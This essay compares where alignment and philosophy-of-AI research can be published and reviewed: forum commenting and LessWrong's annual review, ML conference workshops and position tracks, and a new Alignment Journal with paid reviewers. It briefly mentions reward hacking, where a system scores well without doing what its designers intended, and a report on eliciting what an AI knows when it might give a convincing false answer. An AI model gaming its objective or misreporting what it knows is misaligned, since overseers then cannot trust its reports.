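Readers on the forum review posts mostly by commenting. A good comment can be as detailed as a referee's report, and critics with a lot to say sometimes write a separate post in reply, as defenders of functional decision theory did after Schwarz criticized it. Votes give a rough idea of what other readers thought of the post and the response.

LessWrong also has a more organised procedure, an annual review that it describes as "kind of like our site's peer review process". Users nominate posts, write reviews of them and vote. The review takes place mostly in December and January and covers the previous year's posts, so posts from 2019 came up for review at the end of 2020. The delay is deliberate, because it gives people time to find flaws and lets early enthusiasm fade.

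Few posts make it through LessWrong's annual review. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* counts 6,264 posts written in 2023, on all subjects. Users nominated 662 of them, and 209 (about 3 percent) ended with at least one review and a positive vote total. One hundred people wrote reviews. The numbers were similar the following year, when *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* counts 94 reviewers and 196 posts that met the same criteria. In both reviews, the site selected fifty posts for its "Best of LessWrong" page.

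The organiser of the 2024 review said that few of the written reviews had influenced their own voting. That is one voter's experience, but it suggests that the process is better at rewarding posts that lasted than at checking whether they were right. A written review can still contain a serious criticism, and it has the advantage of being attached to the original post.

### The argument over formal review

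In the winter of 2022–23, the forum's administrators asked people to use the annual review to assess alignment posts from 2021. Users had nominated 88 of these posts. The organiser said he hoped to write a longer review of *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center on how to get an AI system to tell us what it knows, even when a false answer would look just as good to us. He wanted to be able to link to his review whenever someone asked what he thought of research in that area. He also said many researchers, including Rohin Shah and Buck Shlegeris, had wished for more review in the field.

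Shah replied that his opinion was actually mixed. He agreed that a lot of alignment work was conceptually confused or stated points without arguing for them. But he thought reviewers could fix this only if they reasoned better than the authors, and he didn't expect them to. He predicted they would repeat old disagreements about whether a line of research was worth pursuing, when it would be more useful to go through the details. Shlegeris said he took the same view of a review for the forum.

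One commenter argued for something like academic peer review, which he said would encourage clearer writing, catch some errors, help research groups use each other's results, and identify the most important work. He conceded that peer review does all of this imperfectly, but thought upvotes did too. Some people had told him that nothing needed fixing because alignment researchers already send drafts to their peers. He found this unlikely, because criticism from people with a different outlook is uncomfortable to receive and takes work to use, so authors will probably seek less of it than they should.

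Another commenter found a mistake in Shah's argument. Reviewers who reason no better than authors can still be useful if they make different mistakes, because they then notice some of what the authors missed. Shah accepted that he had overstated his point, but he still didn't expect reviewers to catch much.

The logic seems right, and it removes the more principled objection to review. A competent engineer can spot a false claim about training in a paper by a much better philosopher. The remaining objection is the amount of work. Shah already wrote technical criticism in comments and gave authors private feedback, mostly on papers. He guessed that making the private feedback public would take perhaps ten times the work, since he would have to write for strangers and hold himself to a higher standard. He also doubted that his public reviews were worth much to anyone except the authors.

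A member of the LessWrong team suggested that detailed reviews might be most useful soon after publication and broad ones about two years later. If so, the annual review comes at the wrong time for catching errors. The dispute is partly empirical, so a small trial would help. Organizers could pay specialists to review twenty posts in detail, then ask the posts' authors and a third party how many criticisms were both new and correct. The payments would also show what reviewers' time costs. A later group of researchers preferred to start a journal intended to be as fast as the forum.

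### A definition that failed in the comments

The post announcing LessWrong's 2026 rule on AI-written text is a useful example of how commenters can correct a post. Although it is about site policy, it is structured like a short philosophy paper, with an argument, a definition and a conclusion.

The post argues that when people read someone's words, they also want access to the thinking behind them. If a reader asks an author why they are so confident of a sentence that a model wrote, the author may have to admit that they aren't. Such text is therefore not testimony, and authors should not present it as their own. The post then defines "LLM output" (an LLM is a large language model) as text that a model wrote, whether or not a person then edited it, and text that a person wrote and a model substantially edited.

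Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, answered with a counterexample. He often dictates a complete rough draft, gives the recording to a model along with samples of his writing, and edits the result. As he read the definition, he would have to label several of his widely read posts as a model's work, even though he stood by their content as much as if he had typed every word. Another user was two-thirds of the way through a long series of posts written in much the same way.

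A moderator replied that transcription was "a completely different use-case" that he had not thought of when considering the policy, and that light editing after dictation was fine. The test, according to a second reply, was whether Nanda would endorse every claim if a reader questioned him. Nanda said he hadn't understood this from the post and suggested rewording it. He proposed exempting text "written or dictated by a human", and was told that this seemed reasonable.

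A reader found a real gap in the definition and the moderators conceded it, but they did not change the definition in the post, which doesn't mention dictation. Anyone who reads only the post will think the rule is stricter than the one the moderators described underneath it. A journal referee would have raised the same counterexample before publication, and the editor could have insisted on the change.

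The forum's FAQ has a reading list for beginners, which consists of four series of posts. About a year and a half after the list appeared, a reader commented that one of the series had been a confusing introduction, and another reader pointed out that the list had nothing on interpretability. Someone from the site agreed to update it, but it still recommends the same four series.

Other posts go uncorrected because nobody comments on them. On 31 December 2025, Anton de la Fuente posted *What drives LLM bail?*, a small interpretability study, on LessWrong. It received 8 points and no comments. An update to a well-known forecast of AI progress, posted 75 minutes later, received 147 points and 34 comments. The study may be sound, but an outsider can't tell whether an expert read it and found nothing wrong or no expert read it.

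### Where the forum's checking fails

Known authors get more attention on the forum, where every post shows its author's name and established users' votes count for more. The two posts from New Year's Eve are consistent with this, although one pair proves little and the forecast may have interested more people. The forum's defenders accept part of this criticism, but say that busy researchers need a place where nearly everything is worth reading, "even at the expense of some false negatives". This is reasonable for readers but bad for an unknown author with a good paper, who might do better with anonymous review.

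Readers can also mistake agreement for evidence that others have checked the argument. If fifty people upvote a post about deceptive AI, perhaps two of them have worked through the argument, but the score is the same as if all fifty had. The separate agreement vote helps with this problem in comments, but a post's score remains ambiguous, and most people see that score first.

A third problem is that criticism is scattered. A serious objection may be in a LessWrong comment that nobody promoted, a reply posted months later, or a private document the author circulated beforehand. Cross-posting and the annual review bring some of it together. Journals are not obviously better, since a critical article may come out years later in another journal. But authors have usually revised a journal article in response to at least some criticism before anyone cites it, whereas they may never revise a forum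 post.

The forum's most serious failure for people outside the field is probably that they can't tell what anyone has verified. *An Alignment Journal*, written by the founders of a rival venue, calls feedback on such forums "extremely uneven and illegible". The forum shows its discussions to everyone, while most journals keep referees' reports secret, so a specialist who puts in the effort learns more from a good comment thread than from the fact of acceptance. But a hiring committee or a civil servant can't judge whether the comments are any good, so they learn more from knowing that two referees recommended a paper than from reading sixty comments.

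### Posting first and submitting to a journal later

The forum places few restrictions on using a piece elsewhere before or after posting it. Authors can cross-post from their own blogs, although LessWrong's moderators may reject work that seems to ignore the site's readers. Authors keep full ownership of posts that members promote from LessWrong to the forum. The forum's rules don't forbid authors from revising a post and submitting it to a journal or conference.

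The obstacles to publishing a posted draft in a journal come from the journal. The CAIS fellows' articles show that a public draft does not always rule out a journal with double-anonymous review, but it is worth asking the editor before submission. A new title and rewritten text make it harder for a referee to find the post and its author, though a referee who took part in the original discussion will still recognize it.

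## Submitting to a machine-learning conference workshop

An author whose draft isn't ready for a journal can cut it to a few pages and send it to a workshop. The organisers usually decide within about a month. If they accept the paper, the author can discuss it in person with machine-learning researchers, many of whom don't read philosophy journals or the Alignment Forum.

### How a workshop gets onto the programme

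A workshop begins with a proposal from a small team of researchers. Zamzmi and colleagues allow three pages for the topic, speakers and schedule of a NeurIPS workshop, and two more for the organisers and their reviewers. The 2026 deadline was 6 June, about six months before the event. Organisers must estimate how many papers they will receive and recruit enough reviewers that nobody has to read more than three.

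Most workshop proposals are rejected. NeurIPS received 167 in 2023 (Lin, Lourentzou and colleagues, 2023, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Workshops*) and 204 in 2024 (Salim, Han and colleagues, 2024, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Workshops*). Competition is similar at two other large machine-learning conferences, ICLR (ICLR, 2026) and ICML (Neu and Paquette, 2026, *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*).

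| Conference | Proposals | Accepted | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 167 | 58 | 35% |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 204 | 56 | 27% |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 454 | 102 | 22% |
| ICLR 2026 | 135 | 40 | 30% |
| ICML 2026 | 247 | 44 | 18% |

At ICML, the two workshop chairs made every decision without outside reviewers. One of them read each proposal, and together they cut the list to about 70. They grouped the remaining proposals by topic, read them all again, and chose partly by what they called "our personal taste as scientists". At least 60 proposals had some version of "agentic AI" in the title, and the chairs accepted only a handful of these. A workshop on philosophy may have benefited from having fewer direct rivals.

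Workshops on philosophical subjects don't appear every year. NeurIPS accepted one on moral philosophy in 2023, but none of the 102 workshop titles on its 2026 list contains the word "philosophy", "moral" or "ethics". The closest is probably a workshop in Paris on human identity and agency. An author should also check the conference's list before writing anything. The website for *Philosophy of AI in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as an ICML workshop, but it isn't on ICML's list, probably because the chairs turned the proposal down.

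### From the call to the poster

After the conference accepts a workshop, the workshop's organisers publish a call for papers. For example, *Philosophy Meets Machine Learning*, a 2026 ICML workshop on what words like "explainable" and "reliable" should mean, invited philosophers and machine-learning researchers to submit up to four pages, in the conference's typesetting style, through OpenReview. Authors could add an appendix of any length, but reviewers did not have to read it. An author whose argument takes 9,500 words in *Philosophy of Science* would therefore have to cut most of the replies to objections or submit only one step of the argument.

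The deadline was 11 May and the organisers promised decisions by 31 May. Accepted papers could have a fifth page in the final version, which left some room to respond to the reviews. But the calendar had no second round of review, so probably nobody checked whether the final versions addressed the first. The schedule had six oral presentations of seven minutes each, and two coffee breaks that doubled as poster sessions.

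### What the reviewers judge

ICML (2026) asks reviewers for its main conference to rate a paper from 1 to 4 on each of soundness, presentation, significance and originality, and then to make an overall recommendation from 1 to 6. To assess soundness, they may have to check proofs and whether the experiments test the hypotheses. The authors reply to the reviews, the reviewers respond, and the authors can reply once more. The process took three months in 2026, from a deadline of 28 January to decisions on 30 April.

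These criteria don't exclude conceptual work, since a new perspective can count as original and a reviewer can assess an argument for soundness. However, ICML's instructions list "weak evaluation" as an example of a reason for rejection. In machine learning, "evaluation" usually means experiments, so a reviewer could easily mark down a paper for lacking experiments it didn't need.

Zamzmi and colleagues set no common criteria for workshop papers. The organisers of each workshop decide what reviewers should look for, and they can accept a promising idea with an obvious gap because workshops are for unfinished work. Reviewers therefore mostly judge whether a paper fits the theme and would start a useful discussion. This is a reasonable standard for choosing posters, but it makes acceptance only weak evidence that the paper's argument works.

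### The 2023 workshop on moral philosophy

The workshop *AI Meets Moral Philosophy and Moral Psychology*, held at NeurIPS on 15 December 2023, tried to bring AI research together with the study of morality. In the call for papers, its organisers complained that each field uses its own specialised language and that many philosophical theories are too abstract to compute with. They wanted papers that apply a theory from moral philosophy or moral psychology to the design or analysis of AI systems. Their sample questions included which values AI should be aligned with and whether current methods favour a single moral outlook.

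On the workshop's page for NeurIPS 2023, the organisers asked for three to eight pages, excluding references, and promised short papers full consideration. Review was double-blind. The workshop was non-archival, but authors could have their papers posted on its website. The organisers moved the deadline from 29 September to 6 October and the decisions from 20 to 29 October, which still left about three weeks for review.

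The organisers accepted 54 papers, going by the numbers in the schedule. They do not seem to have published the number of submissions, so the acceptance rate is unknown.

The share of papers with a philosopher as an author is also uncertain. *AI meets Moral Philosophy and Moral Psychology* (Levine, Jiang and colleagues), the conference's programme for the day, lists authors for 33 of the 54 papers but gives no affiliations. Elsewhere on their site, the organisers describe two of these authors, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Gus Skorburg, as philosophers. The two wrote one paper together, a reply to Iason Gabriel's work on alignment, and another with four co-authors. At least two of the 33 papers, or 6 percent, therefore had a philosopher as an author.

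The true figure is probably a good deal higher. Eleven of the 33 titles look like philosophical arguments, such as Minji Jang's *Can AI Systems Be Moral Agents Without Being Moral Patients?* (a moral patient is a being whose interests matter morally). If all eleven had a philosopher among their authors, adding the second Skorburg paper would bring the share to 12 in 33, or just over a third. But a title is poor evidence of who wrote a paper, and a philosopher may also have helped with one of the experiments. A proper count would require each author's publication record and the 21 missing papers.

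Most of the reviewers were not philosophers. The organisers labelled 18 of the 32 programme committee members as AI researchers, seven as psychologists, five as both, and two as philosophers (Skorburg and Michael Anderson). If the committee wrote three reviews for each of the 54 accepted papers and split them equally, each member reviewed about five papers, so the two philosophers covered ten at most, and fewer if we count the rejected submissions. The organisers and their two senior advisers, both philosophers, may also have reviewed some papers. Even so, most of the accepted papers probably had no philosopher among their reviewers, which is a serious weakness in a workshop on applying moral philosophy.

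The organisers also encouraged exchange between fields at the event by giving a junior scholar from a different field five minutes to comment after each invited talk. Regina Rini, a philosopher, was to speak on using John Rawls's procedure for ethical decisions to collect training data for language models. Her scheduled commentator was Carlos Mougan, who had co-written a paper on how to define equal treatment by algorithms. All five commentary slots went to people with accepted papers, so a short paper could lead to a chance to address the whole workshop.

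Everyone else presented posters in two one-hour sessions, with 27 papers in each, so a visitor who wanted to see every poster had about two minutes for each. An author could talk at length with a few people or very briefly with many.

The programme also shows how small the group was. Two of the organisers, Sydney Levine and Jared Moore, co-wrote three of the 33 papers. They may well have stayed out of the decisions on their own work, but NeurIPS's 2026 rules forbid organisers and their doctoral students from submitting to the organisers' own workshops. That is stricter than the practice at *Philosophical Studies*, where a guest editor co-wrote the opening article of the AI safety issue.

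### Other safety workshops

Krakovna's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019) describes a workshop she co-organised to connect researchers working on current safety problems with those working on longer-term ones. It covered both fairness and reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted.

Krakovna also helped to organise the NeurIPS 2022 ML Safety Workshop, which took place online. *Workshop on Machine Learning Safety*, by Hendrycks, Krakovna and colleagues, lists four subjects: robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety", which covers wider risks from how people handle AI systems. The organisers offered $100,000 in prizes, half of it for papers that explained how their results related to existential risk. They mainly wanted technical work and used the prizes to reward some conceptual discussion alongside it, whereas the 2023 organisers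 asked authors to start from a moral theory. A philosopher without a technical collaborator would probably have found the 2023 call easier to answer.

The ML Safety organisers do not seem to have published an acceptance rate either. Another NeurIPS workshop that year, on trustworthy and socially responsible machine learning, had rules similar to those of the 2023 workshop. It recommended at most six pages, used double-blind review, and let authors submit the same paper to other workshops or conferences (TSRML, 2022).

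The 2026 workshop *Philosophy Meets Machine Learning* comes closest to the 2023 one in its mix of people. *Philosophy Meets Machine Learning* (Park, Yang et al., 2026) lists Raphaël Millière as a panellist and co-author of contributed papers, and Hendrycks as a co-author of another. Millière also wrote for the AI safety issue of *Philosophical Studies* that Hendrycks co-edited, so the workshop reached some of the same people as the special issue. It also drew machine-learning researchers, such as Yoshua Bengio, who had no first-author article in the issue.

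*Principled Design for Trustworthy AI*, a workshop at ICLR 2026, has a more technical call for papers. Its organisers asked for work on interpretability, robustness, uncertainty and safety across text, images, audio and other kinds of data. ICLR requires its workshops to support a track for "tiny papers", which might suit an author with a single definition or counterexample.

Neither 2026 workshop seems to publish how many papers it received and accepted. NeurIPS could easily publish these figures for its repeat workshops, since organisers who propose a new edition already have to report them for the previous one. Until a conference publishes such figures, nobody can say whether a typical safety workshop rejects most of its submissions or hardly any.

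### Workshops that publish proceedings

The organisers of two older workshop series on AI safety, SafeAI and AISafety, planned to publish the 2022 papers with CEUR-WS, a free online publisher of workshop proceedings. SafeAI accompanies the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and AISafety accompanies the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI).

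AAAI's *SafeAI 2022* promised two or three reviewers per paper. Review was single-blind, so reviewers knew who the authors were, but authors could choose to anonymise their papers. SafeAI took technical papers of six to eight pages and position papers of four to six, so an argument without experiments could be submitted as a position paper. IJCAI-ECAI's *AISafety 2022* had the same review rules and welcomed papers that the main conference had rejected, with the option of including their reviews. Its organisers were also planning a journal special issue.

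These papers are archival in the sense that the proceedings give them a permanent published version, but this may not stop an author from publishing a fuller one elsewhere. The SafeAI organisers called CEUR-WS "archival" only because a paper cannot be removed after publication. They added that authors keep their copyright and compared the site to arXiv. The editor of the next venue will decide whether to accept the fuller version, and a journal that excludes work already in print could reasonably refuse it.

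A call for papers also shows only what the organisers intended. An author needs to find the paper in the published volume before claiming a proceedings publication. For example, dblp, a computer science bibliography, records that papers from a similar workshop on ethics and trust at IJCAI 2023 appeared in CEUR-WS volume 3547. A paper published this way would count as a conference contribution under the British rules for grading university research.

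### How reliable is conference review?

NeurIPS tested the reliability of its main review process in 2021 by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. The committees disagreed on whether to accept a paper in 23 percent of cases. This is more disagreement than it may seem, because both committees rejected most papers and so were bound to agree often.

If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, about half the disagreements, or 11.5 percent of all papers, are cases in which the first committee accepts and the second rejects. The second committee would therefore have rejected 46 percent (11.5/25) of the papers that the first accepted. Two committees that each picked a quarter of the papers at random would disagree on 37.5 percent of all papers, compared with about 23 percent here. The reviewers therefore did much better than chance, but luck still decided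 a large share of the acceptances.

This result only partly applies to workshops. Workshop papers are shorter, their authors usually can't reply before the decision, and their reviewers may come from fields with different standards, all of which should make reviewers disagree more. But workshops probably accept a larger share of papers, so an acceptance depends less on luck, though it is also weaker evidence that the paper is good. If two committees each accepted 60 percent of a workshop's submissions and still disagreed about 23 percent of all submissions, each would reject only about a fifth of the papers the other accepted.

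Review is also under more strain than it was in 2021. The number of workshop proposals at NeurIPS nearly tripled between 2023 and 2026. In 2023 the workshop chairs invited just over 300 people to recruit 127 reviewers, and every proposal received at least three reviews. In 2026 they had to invite 1,021 people to recruit 353, and guaranteed only two reviewers per proposal. These reviewers judge only the proposals, so the organisers of accepted workshops must then find others to review papers, many of them presumably from the same pool.

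Some reviewers now have a language model write their reviews. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, estimated in late 2025 that about a fifth of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were entirely machine-written. The estimate is rough, because the software can make mistakes and the company has a commercial interest in the problem. To address the use of language models in reviewing, ICML assigned each main-track reviewer in 2026 to one of two policies. One forbids language models, and the other allows them for understanding a paper and polishing a review. Reviewers who break their policy may have their own submissions rejected. A workshop has less power to enforce such a rule, because a reviewer who ignores it can lose at most a short non-archival paper.

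### Position papers

An author with an argument and no experiments can also aim for an archival publication at the main conference. ICML has a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view about machine learning instead of reporting new research. NeurIPS introduced a similar track in 2025.

ICML requires the title to state the paper's position, so "Position: Researchers Should Stop Calling Model Errors Deception" would be accepted but "Position: Deception in Language Models" would not. The main text must also include a section called "Alternative Views" that describes and answers at least one credible opposing position. Philosophers already answer opposing views in their papers, but at ICML a reviewer has to confirm that the section is there.

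Reviewers rate how well the paper supports its position, how significant the position is, how clear the argument is, how well the paper covers related work, and how likely it is to start a useful discussion. They must not comment on whether they agree with the position. Schwarz used almost the same criteria, apart from the potential for discussion, when he refereed the paper on functional decision theory, and he too tried to set his disagreement aside. The track also forbids reviewers from using language models at all.

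The main obstacle for philosophers is probably the kind of position ICML wants. Its examples include an argument for or against a research priority, a policy proposal, and a recommendation about how to evaluate research. An analysis of what it means for a machine to have a goal is none of these, so to fit the track, the author would have to say what researchers should do differently if the analysis is right. That may improve the paper, since its readers could act on it, but some good conceptual work doesn't yet have implications for what researchers should do.

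Publishing in a machine-learning journal is another archival route. NeurIPS (2026) will let authors present 88 journal articles this year, 64 of them from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The rest come from another machine-learning journal and a statistics journal, so the scheme does not cover articles in *Philosophical Studies*.

### Whether to submit

The best reason to submit to a workshop is that it takes little work and leaves almost every other venue open. An author can write four pages, get reviews in three weeks, and still send a longer version to a journal. The *Philosophy Meets Machine Learning* workshop also accepted papers that a philosophy journal had recently accepted, so a philosopher could present a finished article to the machine-learning researchers it was about. More philosophers should probably do this, since it reaches a second audience with little extra work.

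Meeting in person also helps clear up misunderstandings that written review handles badly. A philosopher and an engineer may use "belief" or "explanation" in different senses for pages without noticing, but at a poster one can ask what the other means. These conversations leave no record, so later readers of a workshop paper usually have only the PDF, without the objections they could see under a forum post. *Philosophy Meets Machine Learning* kept its reviews private, even though ICML publishes the reviews of every paper it accepts for the main conference.

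The low bar for papers makes acceptance a weak sign of quality. The conference accepts about one workshop proposal in five, but it selects for topics, speakers and organisers, before anyone has submitted a paper. For an author who mainly wants criticism, the low bar is an advantage, because a flawed paper can still be presented to people who may find the flaw.

Travel is the largest cost. NeurIPS workshops have been in person since 2023, when the conference dropped its separate virtual day but kept a livestream. In 2026 each workshop takes place in Sydney, Paris or Atlanta, so the only suitable one for a philosopher in London may be in Australia. NeurIPS (2023) did not pay travel costs even for organisers and speakers, though authors at that year's moral philosophy workshop could apply to have the registration fee waived. A doctoral student in philosophy may have no budget for a trip that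 earns her no formal publication. The founders of the Alignment journal also criticise workshops for not offering formal publication. She would usually do better to choose a workshop she can reach by train, or to post the draft on LessWrong and save the money for a year when the conference is nearby.

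## Venues built to combine forum, workshop and journal review

In early 2026, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel announced a journal, of which they are managing editors, meant to offer both careful review and a recognized publication. In *An Alignment Journal Coming Soon* (MacKinlay and Riedel, 2026), they say they most want papers that need a more rigorous assessment than a blog post gets but don't suit a machine-learning conference.

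### The founders' complaints about other venues

MacKinlay and Riedel think peer review is in short supply because individual reviewers get so little for doing it. In *An Alignment Journal*, a post of 7 April, they and three co-authors went through the existing venues and found fault with each:

- Journals are slow, expensive and conservative, and often unfamiliar with the alignment literature.
- Machine-learning conferences care too much about short-term capabilities. Their reviewers come from a restricted pool, work in a rush and have little motivation, and many conferences have no place for research outside computer science.
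- Workshops filter badly and cost a lot to attend. Their papers are also of little use for explaining AI risk to the public, where people prefer peer-reviewed research.
- Forums are very fast but check work unevenly.

These complaints come from founders who want authors to send their papers to a new venue instead, and they give no figures for how often any of these failures happens. The complaint about overworked reviewers is still plausible, because NeurIPS now has to invite so many people to find enough reviewers for its workshop proposals. The complaint that journal referees and editors don't know the literature is weaker. Schwarz knew the work that came before functional decision theory better than the authors he was refereeing, and *Philosophical Studies* found guest editors who knew AI safety well, though only for one issue.

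The complaint about conferences also has some independent support. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) publishes the papers presented at a reinforcement-learning conference, and until recently it reviewed them all in one yearly batch. In October it switched to accepting submissions all year. Its editors said that when they had to assign every reviewer at once, they chose people for their availability, "not necessarily expertise". The founders of the Alignment Journal gave a similar reason for starting a journal instead of a conference. They want reviewers from neighbouring disciplines, who would seldom be among the authors submitting to an alignment conference.

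### The ODYSSEY trial

The founders had already tried some of their ideas on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference in a series run by ILIAD, an organisation for mathematical research on alignment. Reviewers were to receive $200 for a "useful" review and $400 for an "excellent" one. For each accepted paper, one reviewer could earn another $100 by writing a reviewer abstract, a short public assessment to help people decide whether to read the paper. The average paper had 2.5 reviews at an average of $300 each, so it cost about $850 including the reviewer abstract.

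If reviewers earned at least $200 for every review, an average of $300 means about half the reviews were rated excellent, so either the reviewers did unusually good work or the grading was generous.

The trial is weak evidence that paying reviewers works. When the founders described it in April, they had not yet paid the reviewers or asked them what they thought of the scheme. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to respond to authors after the conference. The founders wondered whether payment should depend on the whole exchange, but they noted that the conference deadlines might also explain why the first reports were prompt. They report no comparison with unpaid reviewers, which would be needed to tell whether the payment or the deadlines made the difference.

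The trial provides more evidence about reviewer abstracts, because some of them are public. The founders had expected reviewers and authors to argue over the wording, but they report very little conflict.

### What Herrmann told Demski's readers

One of the ODYSSEY papers was Abram Demski's *Communication & Trust*, about updateless decision theory. An agent that follows this theory picks the plan that looked best before it observed anything, and keeps to that plan even if a later observation makes another act look better. Demski tries to show when such an agent would not want to rewrite itself to follow a different theory.

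The philosopher Daniel Herrmann, who wrote the reviewer abstract, thought the more important contribution was perhaps Demski's definition of a "fair" decision problem. Roughly, a problem is unfair if it penalises a decision procedure for anything other than the decisions it makes. Demski makes this precise by dividing the world into an agent's inside, boundary and environment, and specifying which messages an agent can send to itself.

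Herrmann then summarised the two main theorems. The first is that in certain fair problems, an updateless agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as it trusts itself to follow its own advice. The second gives conditions under which this trust is self-fulfilling, so the agent is right to have it.

About a third of the abstract is a warning that the theorems rest on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for new mathematics may find the proofs "anticlimactic". The framework assumes that copies of an agent can recognise each other and coordinate. It also treats one agent that might see either red or green in the same way as two copies, one seeing red and the other green. Herrmann points out that this suits updateless and functional decision theory, which treat a choice as an abstract mathematical decision, better than it suits their rivals. Demski himself acknowledges that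 this limits the framework's use for deciding between the two sides.

Readers would have learned none of this if they had known only that the proceedings accepted the paper. A decision theorist who rejects updateless reasoning can see from Herrmann's abstract that the theorems probably won't change her mind but the definition of fairness may still be worth her time. Readers saw Schwarz's objection to how Yudkowsky and Soares used the word "fair" only because he posted his report on his blog.

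A reviewer abstract still leaves out a lot. Herrmann writes that Demski "proves" the results, but doesn't say whether he checked the proofs line by line, which some readers would most like to know. ODYSSEY's instructions told writers to describe specific weaknesses and avoid an overall verdict. Under the founders' plans for the journal, authors who can't accept the wording can withdraw their paper, so an editor will have a reason to soften criticism. Criticism at ODYSSEY doesn't seem to have been softened much. An anonymous reviewer called another paper's main result useful but "a fairly straightforward extension of known results". But the founders chose these examples to show the value of the format, so the typical abstract may be less informative.

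### From preprint to publication

The April post described tentative plans. In September the Alignment Journal published its scope and several rules, and by late October its home page showed more of the process in operation.

| Step | Plan in April 2026 | Position by late October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preprint | Encouraged | Compulsory, with the authors' names on it |
| Papers under review | Editors announce them publicly | The home page lists them |
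| Finding reviewers | Anyone can volunteer | In force |
| Reviewers' names | Secret until acceptance, then public by default | Not in the September rules |
| Payment | Roughly $500 to $2,000 per review | In force, with a bonus for early reports; no amounts on the home page |
| Reviewer abstract | One for each accepted paper | In force, now called a "review summary" |
| Archival status | Tentatively yes | In force |

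An author must first post the paper on one of five preprint sites, which include PhilPapers, so a philosopher doesn't need to use arXiv. The preprint shows the author's name, so reviewers can easily find out whose work they are reading. The founders think trying to hide authors' identities is hopeless now that preprints are common and a language model can help guess who wrote a paper. They may be right, but philosophers lose the anonymity that their own journals at least try to give them, so a graduate student with an unfamiliar name could reasonably prefer *Philosophical Studies*.

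A senior editor then supervises the paper and usually recruits an action editor to run the review. Once a paper goes out for review, the home page shows its title and abstract, the number of reviewers found so far, and a link for volunteers, who still need the right expertise. PeerJ has a similar scheme. Its *List of manuscripts available for review volunteers* includes only papers whose authors have opted in, and volunteering there doesn't guarantee an invitation either.

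Reviewers who volunteer are likely to be interested in the paper, which should make them more thorough, but they may also be more sympathetic than the average expert. A paper on updateless decision theory would probably attract people who already like the theory, and the editor would have to find someone who thinks like Schwarz. The founders argue that self-nomination is probably much less biased than the common practice of letting authors suggest reviewers. That seems right, but the journal also plans to use author suggestions, typically for no more than one reviewer per paper.

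Public listing also has a drawback for authors. If a paper disappears from the list and is never published, anyone can infer that the editors rejected it or the author withdrew it. Some machine-learning conferences publish their rejections, but most philosophers have never had a rejection that strangers could see.

Under the April plan, reviewers would stay anonymous during the review, and the journal would publish their names by default if it accepted the paper. This would let a junior reviewer criticise a senior author frankly while the outcome is open. But the journal would never name the reviewers of a rejected paper, and the founders concede that someone could use this anonymity to block good work unfairly. They still seem to intend to name reviewers of accepted papers, since MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Journal*, list "paid attributed review" among the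 project's main innovations.

Because the journal is archival, a paper published there generally can't be published again in a philosophy journal. This is a serious drawback for a philosopher looking for a job, since a hiring committee probably won't have heard of the journal. The journal will consider an expanded version of a workshop or conference paper, even a four-page one, if it goes much deeper than the original, but adding omitted proofs is not enough.

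The Alignment Journal's founders also plan to use language models. The team's post on adapting to AI describes a tool that suggests reviewers from other fields and another that looks for checkable mistakes before a paper goes to review. They also expect to give reviewers an AI-written report, but only after the reviewers submit their own, so that it doesn't anchor them. The reviewer-finding tool might be the most useful for a paper that is part philosophy, since the editor can easily ignore a bad suggestion.

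The evidence for AI-written reviews is mixed. The team cite a trial in which AAAI produced an AI review for each of 22,977 submissions. Survey respondents rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, with a large advantage in finding technical errors. But the AI reviews were weak at judging novelty and significance, which matter a lot in a conceptual paper, and only 13.8 percent of respondents said an AI review had changed their evaluation.

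### What a review would earn

The founders' April post gives one possible formula for paying reviewers. The base is $100 plus $20 per page, excluding appendices, and an "excellent" review doubles it. Reviewers have four weeks and earn $100 for each week they finish early. Writing the reviewer abstract earns another $300.

For a 20-page paper, the base payment is $100 + (20 × $20) = $500. A reviewer who submits a standard report after three weeks earns $600, including $100 for being one week early. One who submits an excellent report after two weeks and also writes the reviewer abstract earns $1,500, made up of $1,000 for the report, $200 for speed and $300 for the abstract.

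The founders consider an average of about $3,000 per paper reasonable. Two excellent reviews of a 20-page paper, both submitted after two weeks and one with the abstract, would cost $2,700, over three times what ODYSSEY spent per paper. The founders compare the cost of reviewing with the $50,000 to $200,000 that they say a typical American research paper costs to produce. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, covers the first year.

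The formula could distort reviewers' and editors' behaviour. For example, editors with a limited budget would have a reason to prefer short papers. The founders think this is acceptable because a long paper takes more of a reviewer's time. But philosophy papers are often long because they answer objections, and an editor trying to save money might wrongly treat those answers as padding.

The speed bonus is a bigger worry for short papers, because it is worth more than the quality bonus for anything under ten pages. A reviewer who finishes in one week earns an extra $300, while an excellent review of a five-page paper adds only $200 to the base. A hasty standard report would therefore pay better than an excellent one submitted at the deadline. Capping the speed bonus would easily fix this.

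Someone also has to decide which reviews are excellent. If the editor decides, reviewers may write what they think the editor wants, and the editor may rate friends' reviews more generously. The founders mention this conflict of interest and the risk that reviewers will think their pay depends on whether they liked the paper. They have considered letting a paper's reviewers rate each other's reports, which would limit the editor's power but might lead reviewers to trade favours.

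Some reviewers can't accept payment. The founders expect these to include most reviewers who work for governments and foreign graduate students on education visas. They plan to let reviewers donate their fee to charity, but admit this is a much weaker incentive. They also say they will change or drop the payments if the results are bad.

### Would a philosophy paper fit?

When the founders announced the journal, a reader asked whether it would take very abstract philosophy. A team member replied that the team could review a field well only if it had a good editor in that field. He also feared that "even a slight perception of softness" could hurt a new journal that publishes mathematics. But he saw no point in a journal that excluded the work that mattered, and he asked for examples of philosophy papers it should publish.

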